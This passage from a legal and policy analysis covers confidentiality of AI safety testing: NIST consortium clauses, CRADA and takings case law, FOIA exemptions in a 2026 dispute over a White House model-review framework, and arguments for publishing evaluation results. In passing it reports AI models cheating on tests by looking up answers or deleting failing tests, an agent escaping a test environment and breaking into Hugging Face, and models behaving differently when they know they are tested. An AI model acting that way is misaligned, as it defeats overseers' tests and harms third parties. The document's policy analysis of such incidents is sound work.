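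In late 2002, the Air Force decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor. It put people who had worked with Spectrum on the purchasing team, where they briefed colleagues on the company's designs. One official asked Spectrum for photographs without mentioning that they were for a briefing on the competition. The engineer who wrote the specifications had orders not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he attended the briefings. In April 2003, the Air Force sent competitors a draft that revealed several of Spectrum's improvements, and one of those competitors won the contract.

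In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Allegra (2008) found that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the CRADA by circulating the secrets internally to people who did not need them and by giving them to outside companies. The CRADA required written confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, but the Air Force had obtained none. He called this failure critical because many employees released the information apparently without knowing that the CRADA restricted it. A non-disclosure agreement is therefore useful even if nobody sues over it, because the person signing it learns that the material is secret.

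The Air Force pointed to a clause that made Spectrum responsible for its own costs even if the Air Force breached the agreement. Allegra held that the clause barred Spectrum from recovering only its development costs from before and during the CRADA, because courts interpret clauses that limit damages against the party relying on them. A NIST member could use the same principle against the disclaimer in article 3.4.

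A second trial decided the damages. Spectrum claimed the price a buyer would have paid for its secrets just before the breach, rather than the profits it would have made by winning the contract. The company's expert used the Air Force's forecast of 162 conveyors and reached $1,721,373. The government's expert counted only the 71 that the Air Force had ordered by 2008 and reached $477,008. Allegra (2011), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, accepted the forecast but cut the assumed profit margin from 20% to 15% and raised the discount rate, which reduces the present value of future income, from 16% to 17%. He awarded Spectrum $1,211,754, nearly eight years after the leak.

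A consortium member would find it much harder to win such an award. Allegra distinguished the value of a lost secret from lost profits, but he classed both as consequential damages, which article 7.8 excludes. The Spectrum agreement had no equivalent clause. The member could argue that the value of the secret is a direct loss because secrecy was what NIST promised, but it would have to overcome Allegra's classification. It could also claim the money it spent in reliance on the agreement, if a court decides that article 7.8 does not bar such claims.

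Proving a loss is difficult even without article 7.8. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government was liable for publishing a summary of a company's confidential proposal in a trade publication, but the company could not prove any damages. Judge Firestone (2013) found in *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* that the government had breached its duty of good faith under a CRADA, but the company recovered no damages because the government showed that the losses would have occurred anyway.

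A member also can't rely on the contract to stop a leak in advance. A private company can sometimes get an injunction, a court order that forbids a business partner from disclosing information. Allegra noted that injunctions are presumably unavailable for a contract with the government, since courts do not order it to perform its contracts. Damages would then be the only contractual remedy, and article 7.8 excludes most of them.

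### Disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. It objected to a 1978 law that let the agency disclose much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

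The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee that such data would stay confidential, and the Trade Secrets Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality", so disclosure would not be a taking. From then until the end of September 1978, the law explicitly protected data that a company had designated as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation. After that, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the agency could disclose them, so it had no takings claim for those data.

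A marked file in the consortium most resembles the data from the middle period, because NIST promises to protect it. But NIST promises only "best efforts", which is weaker than a ban on disclosure, and the member also agrees to disclosures the law requires. If NIST deliberately published a marked file in breach of the agreement, the member would have a plausible takings claim. A claim over an accidental leak is more doubtful, because the government would not have decided to use the property. *US FDA's trade secret disclosure still a live legal question* (Serebrov, 2024) reported that, as of January 2024, the Court of Federal Claims had not decided whether deliberate or inadvertent disclosures by FDA reviewers were takings. The government could also object that a member with a contract should sue on the contract.

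### Who pays for a $40 million leak?

Suppose a small company has developed a secret method for detecting when a model deliberately does badly on a test. It sends NIST a description of the method, marked as proprietary, under the consortium agreement. Months later, the description appears on a public website. Competitors copy the method, and the company loses $40 million in sales over the next few years.

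Whoever pays, the compensation will probably be well below $40 million, because the company also avoids the cost of making those sales. In the conveyor case, the award was about 6% of the expected revenue of about $20.8 million. The same share of $40 million would be about $2.3 million. Software often earns higher margins than bomb conveyors, so a court might award more, but only if no clause excludes the claim.

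| Who disclosed the method | The company's best claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with a non-disclosure agreement | Against the contractor, for breach of that agreement | The contractor may be unable to pay. |
| A contractor without one | Against the contractor under trade secret law, or against NIST if it forwarded the file | The company has no contract with the contractor, and NIST relies on articles 3.4 and 7.8. |
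| A NIST employee | Against the government, for breach of contract or a tort | Article 7.8 excludes most contract damages, and a court may refuse to hear the tort claim. |
| Another member | Against that member, under any non-disclosure agreement between the two | Without an agreement, the company may have given up the secret by sharing it. |
| NIST, under a court order | None | Article 4.1 releases NIST. |

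The company is in the best position if it has a non-disclosure agreement with the contractor. Article 7.8 is part of the company's agreement with NIST, so it should not reduce what the contractor owes. If only a few people have seen the description, a court might also order the contractor to stop distributing it. But a two-person consultancy cannot pay millions of dollars, so the company should check the contractor's insurance before sending the file.

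If the contractor signed nothing, the outcome depends on how it obtained the method. If the company explained the method in a meeting without asking for confidentiality, the company may have no trade secret left, because disclosure to people with no duty of confidentiality ends the property right, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto*. If NIST forwarded the marked file, the company can argue that NIST breached article 3.4, and the conveyor case supports that argument. The company may also have a claim against the contractor, since trade secret law can apply to someone who discloses information knowing that it came from a breach of confidence. The marking would help to prove that the contractor knew this.

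Whether a leak by a NIST employee breaches the "best efforts" obligation probably depends on how it happened. Mistakenly uploading a marked file to a public website looks like a breach. NIST has a better defence if the employee evaded sensible security controls. An employee who sold the method for personal gain might also have acted outside the scope of the job. In that case, the Tort Claims Act would not apply and the company would have to sue the employee personally.

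If another member leaked the method, the company should find out whether NIST gave it to that member, because NIST's permission to share marked files within the government does not extend to other members. If the government has to pay damages, it might try to recover them from the member that leaked the method, since that member has also signed an indemnity. It is uncertain whether article 7.2 covers such a case.

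The company cannot recover anything from NIST for disclosure under a court order, but it may be able to limit the damage beforehand. A judge can restrict access to a confidential document, for instance by allowing only the lawyers in the case to read it. The company can ask for this only if it hears about the order in time, so it should get NIST to agree in writing to warn it.

### Should NIST answer for its contractors?

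The main argument for the disclaimer is that a public laboratory cannot insure private secrets. Unlike an insurer, NIST charges no premium and has no good way to tell whether a marked file is worth $10,000 or $40 million. The owner is better able to judge, and it can buy insurance, demand a non-disclosure agreement or withhold the file. A $40 million judgment would equal four years of CAISI's budget, though the laboratory probably would not have to pay it, because a standing federal fund pays most court judgments against the government. Taxpayers would still bear the cost, and NIST might respond by accepting fewer secrets or hiring fewer specialists.

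One argument for making NIST bear some of the loss from a contractor's leak is that NIST can best prevent it. NIST selects the firm, writes its contract, and can check its security and dismiss it. A member may not know about the contractor until someone from the firm joins a call. If NIST bears none of the loss, it has less reason to pay for a more careful firm. Allegra made a similar point about breaches by agencies themselves. He wrote that the confidentiality protections for CRADA partners, which Congress had strengthened in 1989 and 1995, would "ring hollow" if agencies could breach the agreements without liability.

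The reply is more convincing for mistakes NIST can control than for everything a contractor might do. NIST should accept liability, perhaps up to a fixed amount, if it forwards a marked file to a contractor in violation of article 3.4 or fails to tell the contractor what is confidential. It has less reason to guarantee the honesty of a consultant the member chose to send the file to. The ARIA agreement shows that NIST can accept responsibility for delegated work, although the credentials and connecting software it protects there are worth far less than a developer's safeguard design.

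NIST could solve much of the problem without accepting new liability by requiring every contractor on a consortium project to sign a confidentiality agreement that members can enforce directly, and to carry insurance against leaks. This would raise the price of NIST's contracts and might put off some small consultancies. But members would no longer have to negotiate with each contractor separately, and a firm that leaked a secret would pay for it.

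## What freedom-of-information law can open

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives everyone a right to federal records, and an agency such as NIST cannot remove that right by promising a developer confidentiality in a contract. The promise still matters because it helps the agency show that the information falls within one of the Act's exemptions. In practice, the law strongly protects information that a developer provides. It gives much less protection to what the government finds out for itself, and usually the least to the standard terms of the agreement between them.

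### How a request works

A requester writes to an agency and describes the records they want. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. Nine exemptions allow it to withhold material, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal to a judge.

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Agencies have little of this discretion over business secrets, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to release them without legal authority. A company can also sue to stop a release, and NIST must notify consortium members of requests, which gives them time to sue.

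The Act covers only records that agencies hold. Nobody can use it to obtain a developer's own files, or those of the president's closest advisers, whose offices do not count as agencies. The Act also does not require an agency to write a new explanation.

### The special rule for joint research

Congress gave companies that sign CRADAs extra protection in 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7). One part of the provision covers what the company brings, and the other covers what the parties produce together.

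The first part bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtains from its partner in the joint work. The ban is mandatory and has no time limit. But it uses the same definition of confidential information as FOIA's exemption for business secrets, so a company can't protect public material, such as a press release, by marking it "proprietary".

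The second part covers information that the joint research produces. The director of the laboratory may protect it for up to five years if it would have been confidential had the partner supplied it. The protection can include a complete exemption from FOIA. Suppose NIST and a developer discover together that a safeguard fails on requests written in verse. If the developer had found this alone and kept it secret, it would probably count as confidential business information, so the director could withhold the joint finding for up to five years, or not at all. The U.S. Code (2010) contains nearly identical rules for metal-casting research.

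NIST used this option in its dietary supplement consortium but not in the AI consortium template. The statute does not require a promise in the agreement, so the director could in theory still protect an AI result after someone requests it. That would be hard to reconcile with NIST's stated intention to publish the results.

Both parts apply only to CRADAs. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 may not qualify, particularly if they are not legally binding. A developer whose agreement falls outside the CRADA statute has to rely on FOIA's general exemptions.

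### When is business information confidential?

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. Courts disagreed for decades about what "confidential" means.

In *National Parks* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington required evidence of harm. Information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The Treasury relied on both grounds in a later case about records from General Motors and Chrysler. According to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2015) in that case, the Treasury had released more than 65,000 pages but was withholding about 452 documents in full at General Motors' request.

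In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the same appeals court created a test for voluntary disclosures that is easier for companies to meet. An industry institute had given the Commission reports on safety incidents at nuclear plants, on condition that the Commission did not release them without its consent. A campaign group asked for the reports. The court held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that the institute might otherwise stop sharing its reports. They also refused to make the Commission compel the institute to hand over its reports just so more of them would become public.

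The case resembles voluntary AI testing in that a regulator wanted candid safety information, the industry offered it in return for secrecy, and outsiders wanted to check whether the regulator was doing its job. The court did not weigh the public's interest in nuclear safety against the institute's interest in secrecy, because Exemption 4 does not call for that comparison.

In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association intervened to keep the figures secret. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court ruled for the grocers by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government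 received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information can lose its protection without such an assurance. Justice Breyer, writing for the dissenters on this point, would have still required genuine harm, but under a less demanding test than the old one.

The Justice Department then advised agencies to look for an express or implied assurance of confidentiality, and to ask whether the government had indicated that it would publish the information. Inside Government Contracts (2019) noted that this guidance does not settle the law but shows how agencies are likely to answer a request. The ruling makes the wording of the agreement more important to a developer, because a clause promising secrecy helps to satisfy the test and one announcing publication makes that harder.

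### A system design, a test score and an agreement

A developer's description of its safeguards is the easiest of these records to protect from disclosure. The developer keeps it private, it has commercial value, and NIST promises to protect it if it is properly marked. It may also be a trade secret, though FOIA defines that term more narrowly than ordinary commercial law does. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the information must relate directly to the productive process. The design of a filter that runs inside the product seems to qualify. If the developer supplied the description under a CRADA, the CRADA statute also bans disclosing it.

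A test score is harder to protect. It is unlikely to be a trade secret, since a court has held that health and safety data from clinical studies were too loosely connected to the productive process to qualify. The score could still be confidential commercial information, because a bad result may drive away the developer's customers. This protection applies only if the government obtained the score from the developer. That is clearly the case if the developer ran the test and sent NIST the result, but if NIST staff ran the test, they produced the score themselves.

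In a similar case in 2010, a federal appeals court in New York ruled on Bloomberg's request for details of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. The court held that these details were not information obtained from the borrowers, because they did not exist until a Reserve bank approved a loan. By the same reasoning, a test score is not information obtained from the developer, because it does not exist until NIST runs the test. A developer would answer that the score only describes the model it lent. That argument is stronger for a report that reveals how the model works than for a single percentage.

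Whether a requester can obtain a score also depends partly on whether the developer was promised secrecy. A consortium member can hardly claim that it expected NIST to keep a score private when the agreement provides for publication. A developer that lends an unreleased model under a bilateral agreement may have been assured that its score would stay private. In a CRADA, the laboratory's director could also protect the score from disclosure for up to five years. A requester therefore has a good chance of obtaining a score from consortium research, but a much smaller chance for an unreleased model.

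The agreement should be mostly open. Its standard clauses on review periods, liability and termination reveal little about a product, and NIST published its consortium template voluntarily. A requester can also argue that the two sides negotiated the terms together, so neither "obtained" them from the other. The attached research plan, however, may name an unreleased model or describe its weaknesses. An agency would be justified in blacking out those details, but it would need a separate reason to withhold the rest.

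### The request for the White House framework

In 2026, a request for the rules of the government's new testing programme led to a dispute over several of these exemptions. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, after which selected "trusted partners" would receive it before other customers. The order provided for a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, but did not call for the framework itself to be classified.

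The White House finished the framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. An unnamed official told Axios that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the text.

Three days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. It also covered the participation terms, members and legal authority of GOLD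 EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which companies report and fix software vulnerabilities.

The group asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public. Agencies have ten days to decide on such a request. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for records. ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) partly supports this claim, showing a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told the group to submit its request another way. The other two agencies did not answer in time.

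Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The group stated in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was not seeking classified information, the benchmarks, or the thresholds for covering a model. It asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September.

The main issue at this stage was urgency. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to extend the cybersecurity law on which GOLD EAGLE depended, and new models were already passing through the secret review. California state senator Josh Becker said the legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing whether they conflicted with the federal framework. Arthur Rothrock runs a legal software company that lost access to two Anthropic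 models in June, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order. He said he could not tell whether the government might suspend another model his product relied on.

These statements support processing the request quickly, but they do not show that the records are public. A court can order an agency to process a request immediately and still allow it to withhold every page.

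### Thirty records, all withheld

On 15 September the parties reported to the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to AI companies, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part.

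The agencies supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
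| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE participation terms. The agencies cited the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both programmes.

The government's refusal to release the records did not necessarily break its September agreement with the group, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite that agreement. A timetable for processing records is not normally a promise to release them, and ONCD's first reply, in August, had already reserved the right to use the exemptions, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026).

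In the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Protect Democracy made its main arguments before it saw the index, so both sides' positions on individual records may still develop.

#### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. In their letter, the agencies assert that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. The White House had earlier defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret, as TechRadar reported.

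Protect Democracy can cite the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government also showed the text to companies. That did not automatically declassify it, but officials may normally give classified material only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. If the companies' representatives had no clearance, the claim that the framework is classified would be much weaker. Whether the recipients had clearance also matters for the 28 messages, most of which were emails to AI companies.

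The government has two good replies: courts do not usually treat an anonymous official's comment as a formal disclosure, and an agency may classify a document after somebody has requested it. Executive Order 13526, the classification order applied in a 2025 ruling summarised by the Justice Department (2025), permits this if a senior official directs the decision for each document. So the agencies could lawfully have classified a framework that was unclassified in early August. A judge would want to know when they did so and who approved it, but judges rarely overrule the government's predictions of harm to national security.

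#### Exemption 3: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. The agencies relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 rather than the CRADA law, the obvious candidate for research with a company. Congress passed the 2015 act to encourage companies to report attacks to the government. It requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share under it. An indicator might describe an unpatched flaw, and a defensive measure might be a method of blocking an attack.

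The Act does not seem to cover most of the withheld records. The framework is a government document about how the government reviews models, and a list of approved customers does not describe a cyber threat. The Act might cover a paragraph containing a company's account of a particular vulnerability, but the agencies would then have to explain why they could not black out that paragraph and release the others. They may have a better explanation than the short entries in the index suggest, for instance if companies submitted the information through a channel the Act protects. Even then, the duty to withhold applies only to indicators and defensive measures, not to everything a company sends.

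The Act's expiry date probably does not affect the case. When the suit began, Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, but it still protects information that companies shared before it lapsed. All 30 records predate that date.

#### Exemption 4: the customer lists

The agencies said they withheld the trusted partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted to ONCD. This claim is much stronger, because companies commonly keep customer lists private and a competitor could use one to approach the customers. If each developer received only its own customers' names, the messages did not reveal the list to anyone new.

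Protect Democracy could argue that it is requesting the government's decision to approve certain customers, not the list it chose them from. As with the Federal Reserve's loans, the approval did not exist until the government gave it. A court might find this persuasive, but releasing the approved names would also reveal part of each customer list. The agencies might be able to release the standard text of the messages without the names. That text could show what the government asked of developers or partners, but would not settle Protect Democracy's concern about favouritism.

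#### Exemption 5: advice and deliberation

Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that a party to a lawsuit could not normally obtain. The agencies claimed three privileges under it. The presidential communications privilege covers advice to the president and the president's closest aides, the deliberative process privilege covers discussion before a decision, and the attorney-client privilege covers legal advice.

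The draft executive order is the kind of record the exemption is meant to protect. It predates the final order by nine days, and according to the index it includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. The public can already read the signed order, but it remains unclear what legal authority the government believes it has for the framework, because the agencies identified no other record on the subject.

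The framework is harder to bring within Exemption 5. If it was final on 31 July, it was no longer part of a deliberation, and the Supreme Court has held since 1975 that agencies can't use this privilege to hide the policies they actually apply. The government might answer that the text was still a draft. Some reporting supports this, since Forlini said the companies were reviewing "the current draft", and defenders of the secrecy said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). But then the government would have to explain why it could discuss an internal draft with companies that had their own interests in the result.

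Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework and told the Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege". That is too broad, because the privilege can still cover a document in an agency's files if it reveals confidential advice to the president. However, in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected the presidential communications privilege for an unclassified foreign aid directive that the White House had circulated widely within the government, and the AI framework went beyond the government to private companies.

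One valid exemption is enough to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy must defeat all three claims to obtain the whole framework. Exemption 1 is likely to be the hardest to defeat, despite the official's remark. The judge could read the seven pages in private to check whether any of them are safe to release, and has good reason to do so because the agencies refused to release even one sentence.

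### British law on the same records

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because AISI is part of a government department. A developer's secrets have two main protections.

Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else, if the supplier could successfully sue over its release as a breach of confidence. The exemption is absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence, so a serious danger to the public might still justify disclosure. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Here the public body must weigh the harm against the public interest and release the information unless the case for secrecy is stronger. The American Exemption 4 does not require this comparison.

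A safeguard design that a developer gives AISI in confidence would normally fall under section 41. A score that AISI measures itself probably would not, because AISI did not obtain it from the developer. AISI could rely on section 43 if publication would damage sales, but a requester could argue that buyers and the public need to know about a dangerous weakness. Separate exemptions for national security and for information from the intelligence agencies could cover some of AISI's most sensitive work.

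No published ruling appears to deal with AISI's agreements with developers. The best guide is a 2006 decision about a contract between Derry City Council and Ryanair for the use of the city's airport. The Information Tribunal held that section 41 did not apply because the council and Ryanair had negotiated the contract, so the council had not "obtained" it from Ryanair. The tribunal accepted that disclosure could harm commercial interests but found that the public interest favoured release. AISI could distinguish its own agreements by showing that they contain technical secrets supplied by a developer. It could redact those secrets, but would find it harder to justify withholding the clauses on who may publish a result and when.

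## The case for publishing safety measurements by default

Under freedom-of-information law, the public has to request a test result and may then have to contest a refusal. Advocates of openness instead want testing institutes to publish their measurements unless there is a specific reason to withhold them.

### Who wants the results, and why

Nobody can check a measurement without knowing how the testers made it. AI models sometimes score well by cheating, for instance by looking up the answers online or deleting a test they are failing. Readers cannot detect this from the score alone, but if they know the model had internet access, they can at least ask whether it looked up the answers. Publishing scores and methods also lets researchers compare models and fix bad tests.

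Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar argument in June 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had just told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross that "making these findings open and available benefits future researchers" and asked him to allow publication "to the extent possible".

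Advocates also argue that the public pays for the tests and bears the risks they measure. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had not agreed to take part in the test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agent was using two models, one of them an internal prototype. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and told OpenAI that "the American people deserve to know the details", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report. Ten House members from both parties wrote in a letter that the country cannot rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance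 AI guardrails*.

Some of the support in Congress is for publishing results on Chinese models, which is much easier to agree to because a report on a model that anyone can download reveals no American developer's secrets. Budd praised CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had been blocked from publishing, but his main concern was Chinese propaganda and censorship. He also cited an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI released in July, so the halt was not total. A politician who wants such reports published may not support publishing results on a prototype that OpenAI lent in confidence.

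### The Canadian institute's default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute set out the position in detail in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay on the website of Canada's industry department. It recommends that evaluators' "default posture should be to maximize transparency", whether they work for a government, a developer or neither. Every report should state at least:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, such as a customer who asks once or an attacker who rephrases the same request hundreds of times;
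- the method, including who or what graded the answers and how far people checked an automated grader;
- the version of the model and its settings, including any standing instructions it received;
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty;
- any conflict of interest.

The last item applies to governments too. An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and readers should know that.

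The essay gives three reasons to withhold material. Some test sets contain instructions for making weapons or attacking computers, accounts of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to repeat them, and published questions can enter the training data of later models. Evaluators should still publish what they safely can, such as how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with a few invented examples. They may also give developers and trusted bodies more detail than the public. To prevent models from training on the test, evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer can use the released ones to generate similar training data.

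The three reasons do not include commercial secrecy. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, so an evaluator could add it, but ISED offers no guidance on trade secrets. This gap matters because a developer may consider some of the required information secret, especially a model's settings and standing instructions. In the NIST consortium, a member that had supplied such details in a marked file could have them removed during the 30-day review. A sensible compromise would be to describe them in general terms, as with a dangerous dataset. For example, the report could say that the developer had switched off one of its filters without explaining how the filter works.

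### What a score of 83 leaves out

The essay uses an example to show why a bare score is not enough. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but it would probably have scored slightly differently on another sample of similar questions. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. ISED gives the interval as 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula, a refinement that works better for scores near the top of the scale.

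A second model scores 87. By the same formula, its interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps widely with the first model's. If the models were equally good and each answered its own set of 100 questions, chance would produce a gap of at least four points nearly half the time. With 1,000 questions each, that would happen only about 1% of the time, so the same percentages would be fairly good evidence of a real difference. A reader who sees only "87" and "83", without the number of questions, cannot tell which case applies.

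Evaluators often give both models the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison, but 100 questions are still too few to separate these two. In the clearest case, the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight. An institute could let outsiders do this calculation by publishing each model's result on each numbered question, while keeping the questions secret.

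The interval measures only sampling error. It does not show whether the model got the other 17 questions wrong or refused to answer them, and on a test of dangerous virology a refusal may hide knowledge. Readers also need to know how human experts score on the same questions to judge whether 83 is alarming. Published results often fall short of this standard. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty.

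### What the international network recommends

CAISI, AISI and the Canadian institute belong to a network of testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first joint guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul that AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on a NIST draft from January. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for transparent, reproducible testing had barely begun to develop.

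The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to define their purpose before they test and refer to it in their report. They should report uncertainty and document the model's settings, whether its safeguards were on, and any attempt to get past them. The network considers averages "insufficient on their own" and wants evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model remarks that it is being tested, they should report that, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

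The governments agreed to less than the Canadian institute proposes. The network wants evaluators to keep full logs but does not ask them to publish the logs, and it leaves the interpretation of results for later. Its guidance also excludes attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, which provide some of the most important evidence about misuse. The Canadian essay was published alongside the guidance as one member's view.

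NIST already publishes scores while keeping the questions secret in AI Technology Evaluation, a programme it launched in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data the developers never see. NIST (2026) promises to publish the name of each eligible model with its task, scores and uncertainty. It protects the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not classified, according to its *FAQs*. NIST also warns readers not to expect similar scores on other tasks or treat a result as an endorsement. The programme began with only three tests, covering quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from a single model. It is useful evidence that an evaluator can publish scores without revealing the questions, but a developer might not accept the same terms for a bioweapons test.

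### How far the comparison with crash tests goes

Car crash testing is a popular comparison. ABC News contrasted AI testing with the US government's crash tests, whose results anyone can read. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed an AI testing body modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Insurers founded the institute in 1959, and it publishes its own crash ratings.

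In its frontal test, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, crashes new cars into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with dummies in the front seats. A five-star rating means that an occupant's risk of serious injury is below 10%, and a one-star rating means it is above 40%. The agency publishes its procedures, reports and data. The U.S. Code's *Passenger motor vehicle information* requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the public crash safety information in a simple form that allows comparison.

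Publication seems to have made cars safer. When the European programme, Euro NCAP, released its first results in 1997, the Rover 100 earned one star out of four and went off sale within months, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation. The Rover was an old design that might have disappeared soon anyway, but other carmakers responded too. They had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so five months after the first results, and the European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from that July. In the United States, *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that NHTSA's programme had encouraged manufacturers to build safer vehicles, but that scores had risen until there was little difference between them. AI benchmarks stop distinguishing between models in the same way, usually much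 sooner. An earlier GAO review, *Highway Safety*, cautioned that the ranking of two cars might change if the agency repeated the tests. Comparing a score of 83 with one of 87 has the same problem.

The comparison is weakest for unreleased models. NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an archived page from the early 2000s, explains that the agency buys its test cars from dealerships, so it does not depend on manufacturers to supply them. CAISI can obtain DeepSeek's models in much the same way, so the comparison works well for those. But CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide access, and the prospect of publication might affect that decision.

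An unreleased model also has no customers who could use its score as car buyers use crash ratings, and the developer may retrain it before selling it. The natural time to publish is therefore the day of release, with a note of what has changed since the test. This would not help with a model like the prototype used in the Hugging Face attack, which did its damage before release. The public's claim to know about such a model rests on the danger to bystanders, so crash ratings, which exist mainly to inform buyers, are a poor precedent.

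Two further differences limit what an AI institute can publish and what readers can learn from it. NHTSA can safely publish its whole test procedure because a carmaker that designs for the 35-mile-per-hour barrier produces a car that protects people in that kind of crash, whereas a developer that trains a model on the test questions may only raise its score. NHTSA can also convert the forces on a dummy into a probability of injury, but nobody can reliably convert a virology score into a probability of an attack. Frazier acknowledges part of this problem, noting that car crashes are immediate and visible while some AI harms may take years to develop.

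### Can a partial report mislead more than none?

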